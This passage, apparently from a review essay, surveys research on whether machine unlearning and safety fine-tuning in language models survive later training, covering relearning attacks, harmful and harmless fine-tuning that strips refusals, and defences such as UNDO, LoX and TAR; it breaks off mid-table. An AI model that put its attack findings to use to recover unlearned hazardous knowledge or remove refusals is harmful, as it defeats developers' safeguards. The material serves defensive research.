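A flat path also doesn't guide training, because when the loss is constant along a path, its gradient has no component in that direction. But an attacker trying to reverse unlearning wants a path on which the loss on the forget set falls steadily while the loss on general data stays low. If such a path starts at the released model, ordinary fine-tuning on relevant data should find something like it. Whether the loss on the forget set slopes downwards therefore matters more than whether the two models are connected.

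A barrier on the straight line between two sets of weights gives the developer little assurance, because fine-tuning doesn't have to follow that line. The paths with one bend avoid even barriers where the network's accuracy falls to chance.

### Paths between unlearned models

In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) looked for paths between unlearned models along which the model always keeps the retained knowledge and never recovers the forgotten knowledge. They unlearned the same trained model twice with different random choices, then joined the two results with a curve whose middle point they trained. They tested 16 evenly spaced points along the curve.

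Such paths were common. On copyrighted text, curves connected models unlearned with NPO or its variant SimNPO, and forgetting and general performance both stayed good along them. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU also gave smooth curves in some cases, but those curves connected models that had unlearned badly.

The table gives the largest barrier along the curve for models of three sizes. Here a barrier is how much worse a forgetting score is at a point on the curve than at the worse of the two ends, averaged over several scores.

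| Share of data to forget | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Larger models and larger forget sets gave smoother paths, but Cheng and Amiri report that unlearning also worked less well in these cases. The barrier of zero may therefore mean only that neither of the 8-billion-weight models had forgotten much.

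The training procedure also affects where the weights end up after unlearning. When both models were unlearned with the same kind of procedure, the largest barriers between them averaged between 1.2 and 3.0. They averaged 8.8 when only one model had received its examples in a planned order, and 8.1 when only one had used an algorithm that accounts for curvature. So a developer can reach quite different regions with the same unlearning objective, but this doesn't show that any of these regions is harder to leave.

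Models along a smooth curve can still differ in ways the loss doesn't capture. With RMU on news articles, the scores for forgetting and retained knowledge barely changed along the curve, but a measure of privacy leakage, which is best at zero, swung between −100 and +100. A developer who picked a model from this curve by its forgetting score could choose one that reveals much more about its training data than nearby models do.

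Cheng and Amiri also examined the straight line in weight space from the original model to an unlearned one. For much of the line, the model behaved like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only further along. The model stopped reproducing text word for word before it lost the underlying knowledge.

This strengthens the existence argument. Suppose, for illustration, that strong forgetting appears only in the last fifth of the line from the original weights to the edited ones. An attacker could then recover most of the knowledge by undoing only a fifth of the edit, and ‖Δ‖ would overstate the distance to a capable model by a factor of five.

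When the researchers interpolated linearly between the weights of unlearned models and those of a model retrained from scratch, every method except NPO showed barriers in the forgetting scores, even when the models at the two ends were about equally useful. Most methods therefore seem to produce models that work differently from one that never learned the material, although differences in how the models order their units might account for some of the barriers.

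Averaging weights can make unlearning more durable. Cheng and Amiri averaged the weights of five models, two at the ends of a curve and three from along it. They tested this on a model that had unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge with NPO. Averaging lowered its WMDP score from 24.1% to 21.5%, which means little because both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia text gave better evidence. The plain NPO model quickly regained the unlearned knowledge, while the averaged model held up markedly better.

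Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text is a mild attack, however. When Fan and colleagues averaged weights from late in training and then fine-tuned on the forget set, the benefit of averaging nearly disappeared as they used more data. Extra distance is also unlikely to explain the improvement, because the averaged weights can't be further from the original than the mean distance of the models being averaged. Cheng and Amiri attribute the improvement to a smoother loss landscape.

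### Forgotten images that come back

The main evidence that moving the weights further helps comes from image classifiers. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) uses them instead of language models because the forget set is an exact list of images, accuracy is easy to measure, and retraining from scratch takes only about three hours.

They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The forget set was 500 pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class. They picked atypical pictures, which a network usually gets right only if it has trained on them. A network will still recognize an ordinary picture of an aeroplane that it never trained on, so ordinary pictures can't be used to tell whether unlearning worked.

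The researchers then unlearned these images with a range of methods and fine-tuned each network for ten passes through the retain set alone. With several methods, accuracy on the forgotten images rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. The network retrained from scratch started just below 50% and stayed there. The retained images therefore could not have taught the networks the correct answers, so the influence of the forgotten images must have survived in the weights.

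This happened with methods that act on a network's outputs, such as SCRUB, and with Circuit Breakers, which alters the network's internal signals. It also happened when the 500 atypical images came from all ten classes. Fine-tuning on images the network had never trained on brought back somewhat less, particularly when the attacker had few or no forgotten images to add. Images it had already trained on may work better because they return the network to something like its earlier state.

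SCRUB was among the methods whose networks relearned almost everything, but a simpler test would have missed this. The researchers used each network's loss to guess whether an image had been in its training data, where chance accuracy is 50%. They were right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the network retrained from scratch, so by this measure SCRUB had succeeded.

### Distance and barriers as predictors

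Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the weak methods had not moved the weights far enough, and their measurements were consistent with this. SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling, which trains the network on random labels for the forget set, moved the weights only slightly. Two more resistant methods moved them further. One of these was more training on the retain set with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, extra training on the retain set did not unlearn the images at all.

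The results for linear connectivity were similar. A high barrier separated the original network from the retrained one, even though both had started from the same random weights. A barrier also separated the original from the more resistant unlearned networks, but not from the SCRUB network.

The researchers then designed three methods around these observations:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set.
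- Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning trains on the retain set while raising the loss at the midpoint between the original and the current weights, which creates a barrier.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning much better than the existing methods. The third method created the largest barrier but moved the weights less than the other two did, and it was less effective. The researchers concluded that distance predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than barrier size did. This fits the earlier point that an attacker doesn't have to cross a barrier on the straight line.

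The table compares Weight Distortion with extra training using weight decay. The attack was again fine-tuning on the retain set alone.

| Method | Passes of unlearning | Forget-set accuracy before attack | Forget-set accuracy after attack | Test accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with weight decay | 1 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Training with weight decay | 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 93.4% |
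| Training with weight decay | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 10 | 52.8% | 61.4% | 89.9% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

Running 100 passes took about two and a half hours, nearly as long as retraining from scratch, so a developer with that much time might as well retrain. But Weight Distortion achieved most of its effect in a single pass.

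Moving the weights further lowers accuracy on new images. After one pass of Weight Distortion and the attack, the network got 9.9% of test images wrong, compared with 6.3% for the network that had barely changed. Across the methods Siddiqui and colleagues tested, those that resisted relearning best also had the lowest test accuracy.

Some influence of the forgotten images also seems to have survived. After Weight Distortion, the attack raised accuracy on those images by 9 to 18 percentage points, to around 60%, whereas the retrained network stayed below 50%. Part of this rise may have come from repairing general skills that the noise had damaged, since test accuracy rose too. But general skill can't explain why the network became more accurate on the forgotten images than the retrained network, which also had good general skills but had never seen those images.

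The results held with a larger network and on two other image datasets, although the ranking of methods changed somewhat. Weight Dist Reg also made networks more resistant when applied after SCRUB or Circuit Breakers. TAR, which was designed to resist tampering, added no resistance in this setting.

These experiments don't establish that distance itself made the forgetting last. Noise damages the network's memory of every image, and fine-tuning on the retain set restores only the retained images and general skills. Training with Weight Dist Reg also protects only what the retained images need and leaves everything else free to change. In both cases, the network could lose the forgotten images because nothing maintains them, and the distance would be a side effect.

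### Adding noise to language models and repairing them

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested a similar method on language models. They first asked whether making a model behave as if it had never learned something is enough to make the forgetting last. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another, which they call the oracle, on English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable in both languages.

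When fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle did. A network trained from random weights to copy the oracle relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The two copies behaved almost identically and differed mainly in their starting weights. The same happened with arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

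A developer usually has no oracle to copy but has an imperfectly unlearned model. Lee and colleagues found that distilling such a model into a fresh network made the forgetting last much longer, in some cases nearly as long as if the material had never been in the training data. The fresh network copies the unlearned model's behavior but has no access to the knowledge suppressed in that model.

Distilling into a completely fresh network costs about as much as training from scratch. The researchers therefore developed a partial version called UNDO, which has three steps:

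1. Unlearn the material with an ordinary method.
2. Damage a copy of the unlearned model by shrinking its weights and adding noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the outputs of the undamaged one.

The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise of the kind used to start training, α sets the amount of damage and β scales the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes. At α = 1 and β = 1, the copy is a fresh network. The main experiments used β = 0.1, which makes the noise small. The relative weight change before the repair is then roughly equal to α.

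More damage made the forgetting last longer, but the repair took more computing power. For Korean, durability rose roughly in proportion to the computing power used, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed α of at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing power. It also needed labels for only about 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

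Lee and colleagues used a more demanding relearning test than most. They fine-tuned each model for 500 steps at ten learning rates and counted only the run that relearned the most. Models protected with SAM or RepNoise regained much of what they had lost, while most of the forgetting in UNDO models persisted.

But the quality of the initial unlearning limits what distillation can do, because the new model can copy any forbidden knowledge that still shows up in the unlearned model's outputs. In arithmetic, the best unlearned model scored 80% on the operations it should keep and 1.3% on those it should forget. The RMU model scored 62% and 6.8%, and distilling it gave less protection.

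The evidence is weaker for realistic models. The models that forgot Korean and arithmetic had only 100 million and 300 million weights, and Korean is probably much easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from the rest of biology. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-weight model from Google, with α = 0.25. It slowed the return of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability. The researchers think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training.

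The Gemma experiment also shows why distance itself can't protect the model. It used β = 0, so the only damage was multiplying every weight by 0.75. An attacker who obtained the model at that stage could divide the weights by 0.75 and recover the unlearned model exactly. Any protection must come from how the later training rebuilds the network. Shrinking the weights may help by damaging the old solution enough that this training produces a partly new one.

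### Why distance is not enough

A developer can also move the weights a long way without removing anything by rescaling layers against each other, as in the two-weight network in the previous section. Reordering a network's units also removes nothing, but it would usually move the weights far and create a barrier on the straight line between the original and new weights, so it would score well on both predictors that Siddiqui and colleagues used.

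Chen and colleagues showed that random noise has the same problem in practice. They added noise to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a language model with 14 billion weights, moving its weights a distance of 404. Its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. A pruning method that moved the weights about as far, 443, lowered the score to 42.9%. After fine-tuning on retained data, the noisy model's score dropped by another 2.7 percentage points. Someone who looked only at distance and recovery after the attack would have rated the noisy model more durable than the pruned one, although it had hardly unlearned anything.

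Another comparison of the methods used Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. The attack trained the model for one pass over the forget and retain sets combined. Extraction strength measures how easily the model completes a forgotten answer given its opening words, on a scale from 0 (it cannot) to 1 (it needs none of them).

| Method | Distance moved | Extraction strength before attack | Extraction strength after attack | General usefulness before attack |
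|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | – | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 81.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

RMU and NPO moved the weights almost equally far, but the RMU model recovered far more of the forgotten knowledge. The two pruning methods moved the weights about a hundred times as far as the other methods, and their models recovered the least, which is some evidence that moving the weights further makes forgetting last. But of the two pruning methods, the one that moved the weights less allowed slightly less recovery.

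Across 30 unlearned models that still worked, the rank correlation between the weights' distance from the original and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. Excluding models made with the researchers' own pruning method, the correlation was −0.10, and among the three-billion-weight models it was slightly positive.

Chen and colleagues argue that whether forgetting lasts depends on which weights change. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it receives. If an input is active in text about the forgotten subject but inactive in ordinary text, fine-tuning on ordinary text can't change the weights attached to it, so edits to those weights survive. Their method, forget-retain pruning, sets 3% of the weights in one part of each layer to zero, favouring large weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

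They turned the same idea into a score to predict durability without running an attack. The score is high when an edit mostly changes weights important to the forget set, and low when the edit also changes weights important to the retain set. Higher scores went with less recovery (correlation −0.78), a much stronger relationship than the one between distance and recovery.

However, the score mainly separates pruning from ordinary unlearning. On average, it ranked the four ordinary methods in the table in exactly the wrong order, with NPO lowest and RMU highest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it distinguishes such methods only coarsely. The explanation is also weaker when the attacker has data from the forget set, because that data activates the silent inputs and makes their weights trainable again.

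Large internal changes can also be misleading because they may reflect a broken model. Ataee and Triantafillou ran a relearning attack on Llama-3.1-8B models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. Models whose processing of general text had changed a great deal recovered little, but only because they had already stopped working properly. Among the models that still worked, those with a larger change on the forget set tended to recover more, partly because some methods had barely changed the model and so left nothing to recover.

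There is a theoretical case for distance, but Rosati and colleagues doubt that it helps in practice. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to get within ε of the minimum in about

√(2Ld² / ε) steps

where L is the largest curvature and d is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum. Doubling the distance doubles this number. A developer who could increase d a hundredfold might therefore seem able to make relearning a hundred times slower. But the formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, and training may need far fewer.

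More importantly, d is the distance to whichever solution the attacker's training reaches, which need not be the original model. Rosati and colleagues point out that large pretrained models are already close to good solutions for many tasks, so d is small from the start. They add that gradient-ascent methods designed to increase this distance have been ineffective. If good solutions form large connected regions in language models, as they seem to in image networks, a developer can move the weights far from the original and still leave them close to another model that has the knowledge they were trying to remove.

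## Why does safety fine-tuning wear off?

Unlike unlearning, safety fine-tuning is meant to change only whether a model uses its harmful knowledge, so later training can undo it just by changing how the model responds. Even training on harmless data can do this, and the weight change can be far smaller than random changes that leave refusals intact.

### Refusals after a little fine-tuning

Early evidence came from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned two models and then gave them 330 harmful requests. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through a paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the share that got the worst grade.

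| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting figures differ because each test used its own system prompt, the instructions given to a model before a conversation. The harmless training generally did more damage with higher learning rates and smaller batches, but not necessarily with more passes through the data. Some kinds of refusal also wore off faster than others, and refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weakest.

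Newer models have the same weakness. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family from 2025. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether a model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Models with seven or eight billion weights and no added defence averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious attacks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data, but that figure comes from the most harmful of many training settings, so an ordinary developer would usually see less damage.

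The larger models tested were no more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. Part of that difference may be because larger models give better answers, not because they refuse less often.

Narrow, practical training data can also weaken refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on school-level maths problems, though harmful data did more damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them after training on 100 harmless examples. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The researchers had safety-trained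 their main test model themselves, so it may have been more fragile than a commercial release.

Guo and colleagues compared the training examples that conflicted most with safety, those that conflicted least, and a random selection. All three did about the same amount of damage. This is evidence against the common explanation that safety fine-tuning wears off because a few unusual examples push the weights against it, so filtering out the worst examples probably wouldn't solve the problem.

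### The safety basin

Refusals hold up much better against random weight changes. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random noise to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. They scaled the noise to the length of each layer's weight vector, so the noise setting equals the relative weight change. They gave each altered model 80 harmful requests and counted the answers that contained no standard refusal phrase.

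All four models kept refusing as the noise grew, until their refusals abruptly disappeared. Peng and colleagues call the region in which refusals hold the "safety basin". Its width varied between models and was greater in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2 than in the 7-billion-weight version.

In sample answers, after a relative weight change of 0.25 in one random direction, Llama-2-7B-chat wrote fluently and solved a simple word problem, but complied with a harmful request. After a change of the same size in the opposite direction, it refused the harmful request but failed to solve the word problem. At 0.5 in either direction, it produced gibberish.

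A test that counts refusal phrases scores gibberish as compliance, because gibberish contains none. Some of the apparent loss of safety at large distances therefore comes from the model producing incoherent text. But Llama-2's perplexity stayed low up to a relative weight change of about 0.4, and a separate safety classifier gave a basin of similar shape, so refusals seem to fail before fluency does.

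Chen and colleagues found basins for general knowledge, maths and coding, which suggests that this shape isn't peculiar to safety. Peng and colleagues think it is, because Llama-2's scores in three academic subjects changed gradually. When Chen and colleagues compared the basins' widths, refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B survived about as much random noise as general knowledge did, but refusals in a Mistral model survived much less. Random noise could therefore remove the Mistral model's refusals while leaving most of its knowledge intact.

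To compare models, Peng and colleagues use a score called VISAGE, the average share of harmful requests refused over relative weight changes from −0.5 to 0.5, where negative values mean the opposite direction. If refusals dropped abruptly from 100% to zero at the basin's edge, a score of 85 would mean that the basin covered 85% of this range. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.3. An early Mistral model scored 74.1 with its usual system prompt but only 20.8 without one, so the basin depends on the system prompt as well as the weights, and anyone running an open-weight model can delete that prompt.

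### How fine-tuning leaves the basin

After training on 10 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-chat complied with 90% of the 80 test requests and Vicuna with 95%. After training on 100, both models complied with every request. Peng and colleagues saved Llama-2's weights after each of five passes through the 100 examples and plotted them on a map of the safety landscape. Each pass moved the model further from its starting point, until it was outside the basin.

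Fine-tuning probably moved the weights much less than the random noise did. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 10 harmful examples for only five steps, at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵. Each step can move a weight by roughly the learning rate, so five steps can move it by about 0.00025. If the weights are about as large as those in Llama 3.1's layer 10, the relative change is at most about 0.02. Llama-2's refusals survive random changes more than ten times as large, yet after this fine-tuning, half of its answers got the worst grade.

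Fine-tuning leaves the basin quickly because it moves in a direction where the basin is narrow. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the basin using random directions, so a basin can be wide by that definition and still be narrow in the directions that training data selects, as we would expect from the earlier comparison of random and worst-case changes. Llama-2 had a higher VISAGE score than Vicuna and was slightly safer after the same harmful training. But this is weak evidence that the score predicts durability, because it comes from only two models and both complied with at least 85% of requests after the training.

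### Does refusal depend on only a few weights?

Refusals may be easy to disrupt because they depend on a small part of the network. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that about 3% of the weights in two Llama-2 chat models mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. Removing these weights raised the models' compliance with harmful requests from almost none to more than 90%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact smaller model.

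However, freezing the weights most important for safety doesn't preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues froze them and fine-tuned the smaller model on harmless Alpaca examples. The table shows how many harmful requests it then complied with.

| Share of weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
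| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing the safety-critical weights helped only when there was very little fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so, the small number of safety-critical weights explains why refusals are easy to remove by editing the model, but not why they wear off during fine-tuning.

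Guo and colleagues describe such a bypass in more detail. They read the model's internal signals layer by layer as it began to answer a harmful request. After harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended up stronger. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting the answer with a refusal-style phrase halved the compliance rate without changing any weights. The model could apparently still recognize harmful requests, but fine-tuning had overridden its refusals.

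Their measurements of curvature are harder to interpret. For each block of weights, they calculated the gradient g of the log-probability of a refusal, averaged ggᵀ over 100 harmful requests, and used the largest eigenvalue of that average as the sharpness. Safety training lowered this sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Harmless fine-tuning then raised it 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer, while the same measure for science answers rose only 1.2-fold. They conclude that fine-tuning makes the final stage of refusal fragile.

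But some of this pattern would appear whatever the cause. If refusing came down to a single token with probability p, the gradient would be proportional to 1 − p. A drop in p from 0.99 to 0.5 would make the gradient 50 times larger and the measured sharpness 2,500 times larger. A model that refuses confidently therefore has low measured sharpness, even if a few training steps can stop it from refusing. This effect doesn't explain why sharpness rose in the last layers while it kept falling in the middle ones. That difference is better evidence that the change is concentrated near the output.

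### Do models drift back to their pretrained behaviour?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that when further training disturbs them, they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

One explanation treats a language model as a way of compressing text. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a token the model gives probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Better prediction therefore means better compression. A model of limited size that has to compress several datasets does best by prioritizing the largest, and there is far more pretraining data than safety data.

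Ji and colleagues prove that, in an idealized model, training on new data erodes the effects of safety fine-tuning faster than those of pretraining. If the pretraining data is k times as large as the safety data, adding a small third dataset worsens compression of the safety data about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. They compare the two original datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring, representing the smaller dataset, much further.

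The theorem does not closely match real fine-tuning. It describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but developers usually fine-tune on new data alone, so the order of training should matter as well as the amount of data. It also assumes that the datasets follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory.

One of two experiments testing this idea used versions of a model saved at three points during fine-tuning. Training later versions on the outputs of earlier ones gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Training loss also depends partly on how predictable the target text is, so the loss may have been lower simply because the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers.

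The other experiment is closer to the loss of safeguards. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster, after which the decline levelled off. The same happened when positive and negative film reviews replaced the safe and unsafe conversations. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. These results are consistent with models returning to their pretrained behaviour, but the second round of training taught the opposite of the first, so they are weaker evidence about harmless fine-tuning.

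The results of Guo and colleagues suggest that harmless fine-tuning overrides safety training rather than erasing it. A model that had fully reverted to its pretrained state should need much of its safety training again, but theirs needed only a few examples. Fine-tuning could also do both, quickly overriding safety training at first and erasing more of it after longer training.

### Extending the safety-related change

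If safety training moves the weights in a useful direction, a developer could try moving them further the same way. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, propose doing this without any more training. Their method, whose name is short for Low-Rank Extrapolation, has three steps:

1. Subtract the weights before safety training from the weights after it, to get the change ΔW in each matrix.
2. Split ΔW into simple patterns, ordered by size, and find the smallest number k of the largest patterns that makes the original model about as safe as the safety-trained one.
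3. Add those k patterns to the safety-trained model again, multiplied by a factor α.

The new weights are

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α · Proj_k(ΔW)

where Proj_k keeps only the k largest patterns. For a version of Llama-2-7B that Perin and colleagues had trained on 65,600 preference examples, six patterns were enough. They set α to 1.25, which made these patterns 2.25 times as strong as before.

They then fine-tuned the model with and without LoX and gave it 100 harmful requests. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst safety grade. For comparison, it also shows the effect of mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data, which works only if whoever does the fine-tuning cooperates.

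| Fine-tuning data | No defence | LoX | Safety examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience | 84% | 42% | 14% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

Perin and colleagues attribute the improvement to flatness. They mapped the model's safety along the LoX direction and the average fine-tuning direction. Without LoX, the model was in a narrow valley near the unsafe region, and fine-tuning moved it into that region. LoX moved it to a flatter area, where it stayed safe after the same fine-tuning. This map is more relevant than one along random directions because it includes the direction in which training moved the weights, but it covers only the kinds of fine-tuning the researchers chose.

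Moving further in every safety-related direction worked less well than extending only six patterns. With α = 1 in both cases, the obedience examples led the model to give harmful answers to 85% of requests when the whole of ΔW was extended, compared with 47% when only the six patterns were. The larger move also damaged the model's ordinary answers more. The benefit therefore came from which part of the change was strengthened rather than from how far the weights moved.

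They also report that the largest safety patterns make up a smaller share of the total weight change after fine-tuning, and suggest that fine-tuning counteracts them. For the ten largest patterns, the share fell from 0.39 to 0.22 in the model with the most safety training. But any unrelated weight change would also reduce this share by making the total larger, so the drop doesn't show that fine-tuning reversed the safety patterns. A bypass like the one Guo and colleagues describe could produce the same result.

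LoX has several limits. Results against the obedience examples varied widely, with 12%, 38% and 77% harmful answers in three runs. In a Llama-2 model trained on only 22,500 preference examples, LoX raised the average share of harmful answers from 69% to 81%. In two Mistral models trained on Alpaca, it reduced harmful answers only from 80% to 77% and from 69% to 66%. It gave no benefit at the highest learning rate tested on maths problems. Perin and colleagues varied the learning rate and length of the attacks, but did not test an attacker who designed the training to defeat LoX.

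Before any fine-tuning, LoX also lowered the main model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale. Some of the model's refusals were just "No" or "None", and with α = 1.5 the model began to produce nonsense. The safety measure counts only the most harmful answers, so incoherence doesn't worsen a model's score.

More safety training gave some protection even without LoX. Increasing the number of preference examples from 22,500 to 65,600 cut Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 47% to 11% after maths training and from 69% to 32% after training on Alpaca. After training on the obedience examples, however, the same increase raised the rate from 69% to 84%. Ji and colleagues' finding that more safety training leads to a faster collapse may therefore hold mainly for data that discourages refusals.

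### Accidental drift and deliberate removal

Tolerance to weight changes protects a model's refusals from random disturbances and lets methods such as LoX strengthen them without ruining the model. But ordinary fine-tuning can still weaken refusals, and a developer can't infer from a small weight change or good performance on the new task that they are intact.

Repair often takes few safety examples, but it is rarely complete. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst grade fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 examples did no better. Mixing 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones cut the share from 91.8% to 23.0%. Peng and colleagues got better results with a similar mixture, which kept both Llama-2 and Vicuna inside the safety basin.

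Tolerance matters less to someone who wants to remove refusals, because the necessary change can be small. A defence would have to make small, targeted changes slow or difficult, which is the goal of safeguards trained against simulated tampering. Tolerance still gives a careless attacker limited room for error. When Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without requiring it to stay capable, full fine-tuning cut the model's score on a difficult knowledge test from 59% to 18%.

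Some attackers don't need to change the weights, because developers often publish the base model, from before safety training, alongside the version that refuses harmful requests. Wei and colleagues point out that anyone who wants a version of Llama-2 without safeguards can already download one.

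## Can a model be made hard to retrain?

Developers can make a model hard to retrain with ordinary training settings. However, the methods that other researchers have tested so far rarely stop an attacker who tries many settings, and those that help tend to make the model much less useful. The method with the strongest theory behind it stops ordinary fine-tuning almost entirely, even when the fine-tuning is harmless. Its designers also proved that a capable attacker can restore fast training by making the model larger.

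### Practising against simulated attacks

The best-known attempt is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the method of Tamirisa and colleagues. The developer starts with an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, this was a form of unlearning that pushes the model's internal signals on forget-set text towards random values. TAR then repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
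2. Measure how far the tampered copy is from behaving safely on forget-set text.
3. Measure how far the untampered model has drifted from its normal behaviour on retain-set text.
4. Update the untampered model to reduce both measures, then discard the copy.

The objective is

min over θ of λ_TR · E[ℓ_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · ℓ_retain(θ)

where E is the average over different simulated attacks and the two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness. The retain loss ℓ_retain combines the ordinary prediction error on the retain set with a penalty for changing the model's internal signals on that text. The main experiments used 750 rounds.

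The last step uses an approximation, because calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights would affect the result of 64 training steps takes a great deal of compute. TAR treats the simulated attack as a fixed displacement, attack(θ) = θ + Δ, and assumes Δ would stay the same if θ moved slightly. It can then apply the gradient from the tampered copy directly to the original weights.

The choice of safety loss ℓ_TR mattered a great deal. When the researchers used a loss that rewarded the tampered copy for predicting forget-set text as badly as possible, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by rewarding high entropy, which means the tampered copy spreads its predictions evenly over many tokens. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every stage of its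 64 steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning. These attacks ran for 500 steps by default, about eight times as long as the simulated attacks. The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on WMDP questions, averaged over the attacks. RMU is the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal signals.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before attacks | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks |
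|---|---|---|---|---|---|
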